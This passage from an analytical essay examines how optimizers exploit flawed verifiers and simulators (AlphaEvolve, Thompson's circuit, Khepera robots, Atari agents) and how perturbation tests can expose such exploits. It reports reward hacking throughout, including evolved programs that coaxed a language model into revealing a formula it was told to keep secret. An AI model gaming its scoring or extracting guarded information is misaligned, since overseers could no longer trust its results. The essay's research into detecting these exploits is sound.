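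### AlphaEvolve and its verifiers

In mathematics, the evaluator can be a short program that involves no physics. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses a scoring program called a verifier. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observing a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited artifacts of the setup. One common cause was a verifier that checked a condition only at a finite set of points when the condition had to hold everywhere.

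The clearest example came from the first problem they tried. The overlap of a function *f* with a copy of itself shifted by *t* is the integral of *f*(*x*)*f*(*x* + *t*). The problem asks how large the smallest overlap can be, for shifts between 0 and 1, relative to the square of the integral of |*f*|. Mathematicians had proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. The proven upper bound of 0.411 was enough to reject such a score without a rerun.

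Georgiev and colleagues do not explain how these functions worked, but a simple example shows how one could. Suppose a verifier estimates an integral from 0 to 1 by sampling the function at multiples of 0.01. The function sin²(100π*x*) is zero at all of those points, so the estimate is 0, although the true integral is 0.5. If the verifier samples at multiples of 0.005 instead, half of the samples are 1 and half are 0, so the estimate is correct. Halving the spacing here serves the same purpose as halving the timestep in Sims's simulator.

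Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would let AlphaEvolve propose only bounded step functions, which are flat except for jumps at fixed intervals. Such functions can be scored exactly. The overlap of a step function, plotted against the shift, is made of straight segments that can meet only at multiples of the step width, so its smallest value must be at one of those multiples or at an end of the range. A verifier that checks all of these points leaves no gaps to exploit.

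Irregularity alone would have been a poor sign of an exploit. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve used step functions to raise a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.961. Its best function has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that the authors found it difficult to plot. It looks as suspicious as the earlier exploits, but it is valid.

Other repairs dealt with rounding and tolerance:

- For a problem about where certain functions last change sign, the team compared a fast verifier that used ordinary floating-point numbers, which they call leaky, with a slower and more reliable one that used exact fractions.
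- Another problem asks for cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other. Two nearly parallel cylinders may come closest very far away, where rounding errors are large. The team required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units.
- In a search for a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance, points that bunch together can make distances look nearly equal. The team divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so bunching made the score worse.
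- A problem about points in the plane gave a score of negative infinity if two points were too close or if three were nearly in line.

These measures anticipate particular exploits. In the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, the researchers could go further and prove that the result did not depend on the verifier's tolerance. The verifier allowed tiny overlaps, but once the total overlap fell below about 10⁻²⁰, known results proved that an exact arrangement existed nearby. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

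AlphaEvolve's candidate for the three-dimensional moving-sofa problem held up under a stricter evaluator. The problem asks for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the verifier removed every part of the solid that left the corridor along the way. If the path moved in large jumps, parts of the solid could presumably pass through a wall between checks, much as the soft robots' cells sank into the floor between timesteps. The team smoothed the path into very small movements and counted only regions that provably stayed inside throughout. They estimate the solid's volume at 1.84, and the rigorous lower bound is 1.81, less than 2 percent lower. Even this bound exceeds the 1.77 they estimated for the best earlier candidate.

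One loophole was verbal rather than numerical. AlphaEvolve was given a game in which it had to write programs that identified a hidden function, and these programs could put simple questions to a cheap language model. The researchers had given the model the function and told it never to reveal it. The evolved programs settled on phrasings that led the model to include the formula in its replies. Limiting the replies to "yes" and "no" closed the loophole. The exploit depended on the wording of the questions and on the particular model, so changing either would probably have exposed it.

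### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson's tone detector, which had to work without a clock, is a well-known example of a real find that failed when conditions changed. One cycle of the 10 kHz tone lasts a tenth of a millisecond, while each logic cell responds in a few billionths of a second. Many people thought 100 cells were too few to handle such a slow signal.

Thompson used a population of 50 configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each configuration onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and measured the output voltage. The score was the difference between the average output for one tone and the average for the other. The search took two to three weeks.

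Thompson also had to deal with an exploit in the ordinary sense. The instrument that averaged the voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that connected its input to its output earned a small score without telling the tones apart. Because the search rewarded small improvements, evolution could not get past such circuits. He calibrated the scoring formula so that they scored zero.

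#### Temperature and position

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At 43.0°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone should have been a steady 5 volts but dropped to zero a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone should have been a steady zero but occasionally pulsed up to 5 volts.

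Without a clock, the circuit could measure time only by the delays of its components, which change with temperature. At normal temperature the circuit had a wide margin, giving a clean output for any tone above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. Heating or cooling the chip shifted this boundary until one of the test tones fell inside it. Performance was therefore flat over the familiar temperature range and slightly worse a few degrees beyond it, which is much closer to graceful degradation than to collapse.

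Thompson expected the circuit to fail on another chip of the same type, since delays and capacitances vary slightly from chip to chip. He did not test this directly, but he loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there. Evolution restored perfect performance after 100 more generations, which took about seven hours at five seconds per evaluation.

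A loss of 7 percent is far from a collapse, and it would count as a false alarm only for a researcher who demands that a perfect result stay perfect. The circuit failed severely under a different change, when Thompson clamped one of the cells whose output went nowhere. A digital designer would expect this change to be as harmless as renaming a variable that a program never reads.

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its chip. Their account goes beyond Thompson's paper, which reports perfect operation over a range of 10 degrees, small faults outside that range, and no test on a second chip. Thompson is not among the collection's many coauthors, whereas most of its other stories come from the people who ran the experiments.

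#### Evolving for several chips at once

Thompson said the outstanding problem with his approach was excessive tailoring to the exact conditions of the search. To address this, he planned to use about ten chips of the same type from separate batches, keep them at different temperatures with heat pumps, and vary their power-supply voltage. Each candidate would run on all the chips and be scored on its performance under all the conditions. Because the chips would work in parallel, the search would be no slower.

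He was optimistic because the first circuit already worked throughout the temperature range it had been exposed to during evolution, and because the population had adapted quickly to a new region of the chip. But he acknowledged that success was not certain, since no search could include every combination of conditions.

### Whether the circuit was an exploit

Thompson's circuit is not an exploit as defined earlier. It told the two tones apart on real hardware, and no part of its score came from a measurement error. Its reliance on odd physical effects was not a loophole either, because Thompson had set out to let evolution use whatever the silicon could do, including behavior that designers normally suppress.

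The strongest argument for calling the circuit an exploit comes from an engineer who wants to load one configuration onto thousands of chips. That engineer could say that testing on one chip over one temperature range was a flaw in the evaluator, and that the circuit scored well because of it. But this changes the task from detecting tones on one particular chip to detecting them on any chip. The circuit solved the original task and probably not the broader one, while the straight-through circuits that Thompson ruled out by calibration solved neither.

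Whether a find can recover after conditions change may be more informative than how far its score first drops. When the tone-detecting circuit was moved to another part of its chip, it kept 93 percent of its score, and evolution recovered the rest in 2 percent of the generations it had taken to find the circuit. Once Sims had patched his simulator, the twitching creatures had no comparable way to recover. This inference rests on very few cases, and a circuit that can adapt to a new location may be unusually tolerant of change.

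Other finds are harder to classify. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected an exploit and tested it on every possible input, expecting to find an error in the scoring, but it passed every test. The solution relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules. It would presumably fail on an engine that used a different order, although it is correct on the original one.

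AlphaEvolve produced a similar case on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. The prompt was for a method that works on *n* × *n* grids of every size, but the verifier scored only sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for every perfect square, including 2025, where the answer is 2,112 tiles. Its results on other sizes were inconsistent. So it solved the Olympiad problem but not the general one, and its method would look like an exploit on other sizes to anyone who expected a general solution.

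*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) says that, as part of the method, mathematicians must design the scoring code to reflect the intended mathematics and supply the arguments that extend a pattern on a finite test set to a general statement.

A correct strategy can also lose part of its score because of its wording. In a logic puzzle with three guards, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have earned $110 every time. It averaged only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards often misunderstood its questions. Two rewordings of essentially the same question were easier for the guards to follow and raised the average to $93 and $94.

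### The cases nobody counted

None of these case reports shows how often the rule of thumb is right. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. A collection chosen this way can show that simulators have exploitable flaws, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many exploits collapse when conditions change.

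Reported cases probably overstate how often exploits collapse when conditions change. A collapse gives the researcher a reason to investigate and something to report, while an exploit that survives may pass as a success. Suppose that half of 100 exploits would collapse on a rerun, and that researchers notice 45 of those 50 but only 5 of the 50 that survive. Then 90% of the exploits they notice would be ones that collapse, although the true rate is 50%. The known exploits that survived, such as the evolved programs and digital organisms that beat their tests on any input, came to light because someone inspected them or noticed a strange result.

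False alarms are even less visible, because a researcher who reruns a genuine solution, sees it break and discards it as an exploit has no reason to write about it. Thompson's circuit is famous partly because he believed in it enough to find out why it behaved as it did. Highly optimized tolerance predicts that designs like this should be common, but that prediction concerns one class of models and doesn't show how often such designs actually occur.

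The AlphaEvolve experiments are closer to a complete record because Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, which leaves 8 where it did worse. There is no similar tally of how many searches turned up a loophole, how many of those loopholes a finer grid would have exposed, or how many valid constructions failed a check. These figures would help to estimate the collapse rates used in the likelihood ratio. To get them, researchers would have to rerun every surprising result, including those they already trusted, under the same set of changes, and then determine by some other means which were exploits.

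## Experiments that vary noise and physics in robot simulators

Roboticists can run a controller on a real robot to check, independently of the perturbation test, whether its simulated solution was genuine. If the robot does the task, the controller's score did not come from the simulator's mistakes. If the robot fails, the controller may have exploited the simulator or may just be too fragile for real conditions, but the simulated score was misleading either way. When the simulator is under suspicion, running the controller in a version with corrected physics can serve as a similar check.

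### Three levels of noise on the Khepera robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how the noise in a simulator affects whether controllers evolved in it work on a real robot. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled research robot 5.8 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and can also measure light. They fitted the simulator's equations to measurements from the real robot, then used the simulator to evolve neural networks for two tasks. One was to keep moving around a small arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders, and the other was to drive towards a desk lamp.

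They ran the search with no noise, with the level of noise they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all. They then loaded the controllers onto the Khepera and scored each one out of ten, by eye, for how closely its real behavior matched its simulated behavior.

| Noise in the simulator | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking | Lowest match in ten runs |
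|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2 |

Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks. The evidence is modest because the researchers gave the marks themselves, and each average covers only five controllers whose marks varied widely. Some controllers that evolved without noise scored 8. But the direction of the mismatch was fairly consistent. Most controllers from the noise-free simulator moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, and most from the doubly noisy one moved more smoothly or responded less.

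One controller from the noise-free simulator fits the rule of thumb well. In simulation it always turned exactly 90 degrees, so it followed an endless circuit around the room and scored well. The real Khepera never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it hit objects because the network ignored the sensors on one side. A little noise in the simulator would probably have exposed this flaw before anyone put the controller on a robot.

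A light-seeking controller from the doubly noisy simulator, by contrast, depended on the excess noise. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were barely lit, and neither reading was high enough to drive its wheel. In the simulator, the excess noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The controller was nearly optimal there. The real robot had half as much noise, and with this controller it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

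This controller exploited noise that the real world did not contain, so reducing the noise would have exposed it, while adding more probably would not have. Researchers who perturb noise should therefore both increase and decrease it, although the usual practice is only to increase it.

Jakobi and colleagues report that no controller behaved entirely differently in reality than it had in simulation, and they conclude that the match between the two is a matter of degree. They also caution that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than many other robots.

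### Separating what a simulator shares with reality

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, developed a theory of how to build simulators that do not reward such controllers. The theory starts from the fact that every simulator leaves out most of the world and models the rest inaccurately.

Jakobi divides a simulator's features into two groups. *Base set aspects* model real interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the designer has chosen to include, such as how a sensor's reading changes near a wall. *Implementation aspects* are everything else the designer had to add to make the simulation run, and they have no basis in reality. Suppose the designer knows that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. That range is a base set aspect. The simulator still has to return a specific number,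 and whether it always returns 7 or varies within the range is an implementation aspect, unless the real sensor does the same.

He argues that a controller will work in reality if it depends only on base set aspects and can tolerate their inaccuracies. To force the search to produce such controllers, he randomly varies every implementation aspect between trials, widely enough that no controller can rely on it. He also varies the base set aspects between trials, but only slightly, based on how inaccurate the designer thinks they are.

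An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose one controller scores 100 when an implementation aspect has a certain value and 0 otherwise, while another ignores the aspect and always scores 80. If the simulator always uses that value, the first controller wins every comparison. If the aspect instead has a 50 percent chance of taking that value in each trial, the first controller averages 50. To match the second over ten trials, it would need the value to come up at least eight times, which happens about 5 percent of the time, and it would need the same luck whenever the search scored it again.

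Jakobi concludes from the light seeker that the variation must happen between trials, and that noise within each trial is not enough. The light seeker could rely on the excess noise because every trial contained it. If the noise level had changed from trial to trial, a controller that needed a lot of noise would have failed in the low-noise trials.

The same division can guide a perturbation test after a search has finished. A researcher can change implementation aspects freely, because no controller that works in reality should need them. She should change base set aspects only by about as much as the simulator is likely to be wrong, since a larger change could break a controller that would work on the robot. A collapse after a change to an implementation aspect is therefore stronger evidence of an exploit than a collapse after a large change to a base set aspect such as wheel speed.

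Jakobi acknowledges several limitations of the method. Implementation aspects can be hard to spot, and a designer can't vary one that she hasn't noticed. Too much variation may prevent any reliable controller from evolving. The method also rules out solutions that use features of the world nobody thought to model, and Jakobi cites Thompson's work on evolved circuits as an example of such solutions. Randomization therefore excludes some unusual but genuine solutions along with the exploits, much as a strict perturbation test does.

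### A maze made of two corridors

Jakobi tested the theory with deliberately crude simulators. In his first experiment, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side when it reached a T-junction.

The simulator had about 300 lines of code and did not contain a T-junction. It modeled how the robot moves, how its infrared sensors respond to the walls of an endless straight corridor, and how its light sensors respond to a bright light. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another. The robot then faced a wall with open space on either side, as it would at a real junction, but behind it was a continuous wall where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrary, setting them to their maximum in some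 trials, low in others, and random in others.

The program also varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit stretch. It changed the sensors' response slightly and added a small error to the wheel speeds, which made the robot curve when it should have gone straight. Each evaluation averaged ten trials. About 1,000 generations took four hours on a workstation. Jakobi estimated that the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

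He then ran one of the evolved networks on the Khepera 60 times, in corridors of three widths, and it did the task every time. The narrowest real corridor was 11 cm wide and no simulated corridor was narrower than 13 cm, so the network also worked slightly outside the range of widths in which it evolved.

### A camera under flashing lights

The second experiment used Sussex University's gantry robot, a camera that moves along motorized rails as if it were a small wheeled vehicle. The robot had to steer towards a white triangle on a black wall and not towards a white square beside it.

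Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers for this task on the real gantry in about 36 hours. The controllers were about 80 percent reliable in certain lighting, but failed if the blinds were open during the day or the overhead lights were not on in the right way. The researchers then hung lamps above the arena that switched on and off at different frequencies. Under these "disco lights" the controllers failed completely. Like Thompson's circuit, they had evolved on physical hardware and still depended on something irrelevant to the task. Evaluating on real hardware removes simulation artifacts, but the search can still rely on whatever the laboratory happens to hold constant.

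Jakobi's simulator modeled very little optics. A pixel aimed at a black wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and a pixel aimed at either white shape returned 14 or 15. In each trial, the program either varied the values within these ranges over time, varied them as the robot turned, or held them constant. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could return anything, so reliable controllers had to ignore those pixels. The program also shifted the camera angle, the corners of the shapes and the motors' behavior a little from trial to trial.

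Jakobi tested one evolved network on the real gantry with the disco lights on. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the lights. In three others the robot ran out of time, and he thinks it would almost certainly have reached the triangle in longer trials.

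These are strong results for such crude simulators, but they do not show how much of the success came from the randomization, because Jakobi reports no runs with the variation switched off. The comparison with the earlier gantry controllers is also imperfect, because he changed the network type and search algorithm after the earlier ones produced no reliable controllers in his simulator. The 1995 experiments compare noise conditions directly, but they scored the results subjectively and included few runs.

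### Measuring the gap to reality

Randomization protects only against dependence on features that the designer thought to vary. In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux addressed the problem more directly by making agreement between the simulation and the real robot one of the goals of the search. They hypothesized that a controller's efficiency in simulation often conflicts with how well it transfers to the real robot, because the most efficient controllers in simulation tend to exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly.

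The algorithm measures the disparity between a controller's behavior in simulation and its behavior on the robot. Since testing every candidate on the robot would take far too long, it tests only a few and uses the results to build a fast model that predicts the disparity of the others. The search then selects controllers with the best trade-offs between high simulated score and low predicted disparity. Suppose one walking gait covers 2 meters in simulation but 0.3 meters on a real floor, while another covers 1.5 meters in simulation and 1.4 on the floor. A search on simulated score alone would choose the first gait, even though the second walks much farther on the real floor.

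Koos and colleagues compared this approach with others, including a noise-based method inspired by Jakobi's. They used a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. They report that, for both robots, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find efficient controllers that transferred well.

If their hypothesis is right, the top-ranked candidates in simulation are more likely to be exploits than those ranked lower, so a researcher should consider an exploit more likely from the outset when a score sets a record. However, the disparity measure is ambiguous in the same way as a rerun, because a genuine but fragile solution can also produce a large disparity.

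### The can that jumped out of the basket

In these evolutionary experiments, the search had thousands of chances to find and exploit the simulator's flaws. A benchmark for already trained robot policies is different because the policies do not adapt to their scores, so a flaw in the simulator can lower a policy's score as easily as raise it.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimuGuard, a tool for finding such cases. Most of its experiments used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that computes contacts with NVIDIA's PhysX engine in steps of 4 milliseconds. In one episode, a model called LingBot-VA placed a can inside a basket and let go. Within a single step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The 10-gram can gained about 2.4 joules with no physical source and flew out of the basket,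 and the benchmark recorded a failure.

SimuGuard records the motor commands, the position and speed of every object, and every contact at each physics step. If an object starts moving at a contact faster than gravity or the robot could have moved it, SimuGuard flags the motion as a contact artifact. For example, an object that has dropped 10 cm should be moving at about 1.4 meters per second, so SimuGuard flags it only if it is moving at more than 1.5 times that speed.

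The tool then replays the episode by rebuilding the scene from its seed and reapplying the recorded motor commands, which reproduces the original bit for bit. It has to start from the beginning because PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects are touching, and a restored run drifts by millimeters or centimeters. Next, SimuGuard repeats the replay but changes one parameter 0.1 seconds before the artifact, so the runs are identical up to the change.

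This timing matters for any perturbation test in a simulator with contacts, because small differences early in an episode can grow into different results. When Zhou and colleagues applied a change from the first step, it also altered episodes whose outcomes did not depend on an artifact. A late change isolates the event that the researcher wants to explain.

### Finding the cause

PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket at the start of an artifact, but the two had never overlapped. In the episodes the researchers traced, the pieces involved were typically 15 mm apart. The engine removes an overlap by pushing the objects apart within one step, and moving 21.5 mm in one 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 meters per second.

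The false overlap came from a fixed threshold in the collision code, which compares shapes using small triangles. PhysX 5.3.1 treats a triangle with sides *ab* and *ac* as having no usable area if |*ab* × *ac*|² is at most 2⁻²³, with lengths in meters. That is an area of about 1.7 square centimeters, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below it. PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, or about 0.06 square millimeters. When the researchers ran the collision code with the newer threshold on 20 recorded false contacts, all 20 disappeared, while four real contacts kept their depth.

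They tried several parameters before settling on this explanation, so the study is a useful test of how much the choice of parameter matters. In one experiment, they placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, with no robot, and counted how often PhysX threw it out. In another, they replayed 21 episodes in which LingBot-VA had failed and the can had jumped.

| Change to the simulator | Resting cans thrown out | Failures that became successes, of 21 | Median top speed in the replays |
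|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | (all 21 failed) | not given |
| Can ten times heavier | 90% | 14 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 90% | 12 | 11.20 m/s |
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 18 | 1.39 m/s |

Solver iterations are the rounds of calculation in which the engine works out contact forces, and the separation speed is the fastest rate at which it may push overlapping objects apart. In the resting test, a researcher who varied only the can's mass or the number of iterations would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the throw was physically realistic.

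In the replays, a heavier can turned 14 failures into successes and more iterations turned 12, although neither change removed the false overlap. Almost any change may make a thrown can land somewhere else, including back in the basket, so a different outcome is weak evidence that the changed parameter was the cause. The can's speed is more informative, and only the limit on separation speed kept it low. In MuJoCo, a different physics engine that removes overlaps over several steps, only 5 percent of the resting cans were thrown out.

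### An artifact that mostly hurt correct behavior

Artifacts were concentrated in five tasks in which the robot puts an object into a thin-walled container. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks. Artifacts appeared in 40 of the 44 failures (91 percent) and 19 of the 216 successes (9 percent).

This is nearly the reverse of the usual exploit, because the policy had often done the task correctly and a simulator error lowered its score. Even the benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. RoboTwin skips any seed on which its demonstration fails, and 16 of the 22 seeds it skipped on the can task contained an artifact. With the separation speed limited, 13 of the demonstrations succeeded.

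The 19 successes show why a researcher can't assume that every artifact hurts performance. Sixteen of them were on the can task, where an ejected can sometimes falls back into the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed all 59 episodes with the limit active only around the artifact and only on the ejected object, 21 of the 40 failures became successes, but 10 of the 19 successes became failures. The success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1 to 87.3 percent. Correcting only the failures would have inflated it to 91.2 percent.

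Some of the 10 lost successes may have been correct placements that the replay spoiled. The policy chose the recorded commands based on what it saw in the original episode, and it might have acted differently if it had seen the can behave differently. As a control, the researchers applied the same limit to 133 episodes without artifacts. No outcome changed, so the short intervention is unlikely to have spoiled many correct placements.

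The most convincing check was to fix the collision threshold and rerun the policies. In 100 new episodes on the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times, against 89 with the original engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks the repair made almost no difference, with 719 successes in 780 episodes, against 721 with the original engine. The repair also changed which of five models ranked first. In the original engine it was HyVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into actions. In the repaired engine, the five models ranked in the same order as in tests on a real robot.

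Other benchmarks contained different flaws, with smaller effects. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states had objects partly inside the floor or table, and the physics engine pushed them out before the policy acted. The tested policy succeeded in 96.2 percent of episodes that began this way and 94.8 percent of the others, so the flaw hardly affected its score. In RoboLab, objects sometimes stuck to a gripper that was fully open. Dropping the episodes flagged for this raised the two tested policies' scores slightly, from 28.1 to 29.2 percent and from 8.8 to 9.1 percent, so the sticking did not seem to help them.

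Automatic detection of such artifacts still needs human judgment. Five robotics engineers watched 40 clips of flagged events from the can task and judged 37 of them physically implausible. But on RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26 and 30 percent of the flags that people checked were real artifacts. Correcting scores from the flags alone on those two benchmarks would mostly change episodes without real artifacts.

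### When the repair changes the task

Limiting the separation speed worked well as a brief intervention in a replay, but not as a permanent setting. When Zhou and colleagues kept the limit on throughout new episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate on the Place Object Basket task was 50 percent, down from 90 percent on the same seeds without the limit. The reported rate was 87.5 percent. HyVLA's success rate on this task fell from 95 to 45.5 percent.

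The limit was no longer a valid perturbation because it had changed the task, so the fall was not evidence that the policy had lost an exploit, though it could look that way out of context. Only two of LingBot-VA's 20 original episodes on those seeds contained an artifact, too few to account for the loss. Lowering the collision threshold removed the false contacts at their source, and LingBot-VA still succeeded in 20 of 20 episodes on the same task. The limit probably changed the task because a gripper that holds an object also relies on the engine to push the two apart when they overlap.

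The average score hid this. Over the five tasks, LingBot-VA scored 87.1 percent with the permanent limit and 81.8 percent without it on the same seeds, because gains on the tasks with many artifacts outweighed the loss on Place Object Basket. To notice that a repair has altered a task, a researcher has to look at each task separately, especially those where the flaw rarely appeared, since a correct repair should barely change their scores.

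## Experiments in which competent game and control policies also break

The likelihood ratio requires an estimate of how often genuine solutions collapse under perturbation. Reinforcement learning can provide better estimates than evolved circuits can, because researchers often train many policies for one task and test them all under changed conditions. Competent policies rarely collapse on some axes of perturbation, but most collapse on others.

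### Memorized games and sticky actions

During the 2010s, the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator, became a standard test for reinforcement learning. The console had no source of randomness, so almost every game started in the same state, and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. An agent could score well by repeating moves that had worked before, without looking at the screen.

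Researchers designed an algorithm called the Brute that records every sequence of moves it tries. In a deterministic game, one attempt is enough to learn how well a sequence scores, so the Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. Its developers reported in 2015 that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

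*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced sticky actions, a perturbation in which the emulator has a 25 percent chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous move and ignoring the new one. This has little effect on an agent that watches the screen, because a new move starts a third of a frame late on average (0.25/0.75) and the games run at about 60 frames per second. It disrupts a memorized sequence much more, because each change of move has a 75 percent chance of happening on time. A sequence with 20 changes runs exactly as memorized about 0.3 percent of the time.

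The table compares the Brute's average scores, without and with sticky actions, to those of two algorithms that choose moves from what is on the screen. DQN does this with a neural network, and Sarsa(λ) uses hand-designed visual features.

| Game | Brute | DQN | Sarsa(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 |
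| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 |

The Brute lost at least 62 percent of its score in every game, although it had barely scored in Freeway before. The other two algorithms lost at most 19 percent in any of their ten results, and DQN improved slightly in two games. The rule of thumb worked well on this axis, with no false alarms in those ten cases.

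However, each algorithm learned from scratch with sticky actions, so the low scores show that the Brute can't learn to play a noisy game. This is slightly different from showing how well one of its good sequences works when replayed under noise.

The clean separation is also partly by design, because Machado and colleagues wanted a perturbation that would not hurt algorithms that don't rely on determinism. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones would not have met this requirement. In Q\*bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid, and one wrong move can send it over the edge. With sticky actions, a competent agent can stop pressing before it reaches the edge, and the emulator will probably stop repeating the old move in time.

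Another common perturbation can instead be too weak to expose memorization. Many researchers made the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, before it could start playing. Everything after the wait is still deterministic, so the agent can memorize a sequence of actions for each possible wait. According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still perform well under this perturbation, and in Freeway the wait has no effect.

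They also reproduce a 2015 experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone on 61 games. An agent that had learned to memorize did much worse once the researchers added mild randomness. Another agent, trained with some randomness, did worse than the memorizer in the deterministic games but held up better in the noisy ones.

### Fragile routes that researchers repaired

Memorized sequences can also be useful. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of precise moves between rewards. By 2019, the best algorithms averaged about 11,500 points on that game, and none had scored above zero on Pitfall when tested with randomness, unless they used human demonstrations. Researchers at Uber AI Labs made progress on both games with Go-Explore, an algorithm that first finds a fragile solution and then makes it robust.

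In *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), the first phase keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the emulator to that saved state, makes up to 100 random moves, and adds any new situations to the archive along with the moves that led there. It uses no neural network and outputs lists of moves. Ecoffet and colleagues write that these lists are not robust to any randomness.

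The second phase trains a neural network to match the recorded score with randomness switched on. Training starts near the end of the recorded sequence. Once the network scores as well as the recording from there, the algorithm moves the starting point back a little and repeats this until the network can play the whole game.

In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues ran an improved version on eleven games that were hard for earlier algorithms. Sticky actions were the accepted standard by then, and their comparison excluded any algorithm tested only with random waits. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

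| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm, sticky actions | Recorded moves, no randomness | Trained policy, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The trained policies beat the average human in all eleven games. They outscored the recorded moves in seven, partly because each policy learned from the recordings of ten separate runs. In Gravitar the policy reached only 57 percent of the recorded score, so training did not preserve everything the first phase found.

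Go-Explore also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, in some cases behind a latched door. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, never earned a reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore found action sequences that worked, and its second phase turned them into reliable policies in 198 of 200 runs.

A researcher who applied the rule of thumb to the recorded moves would have discarded all of these routes. The recordings were useless as policies because they could not react to anything, but each one showed that a route existed and roughly where it went.

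Some of the recordings were real exploits. In Montezuma's Revenge, a certain series of moves triggers a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 first-phase runs finished the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues checked for the bug directly and removed the sequences that used it before the second phase. Testing with sticky actions could not have separated these sequences from the others, because the sequences without the bug were just as fragile.

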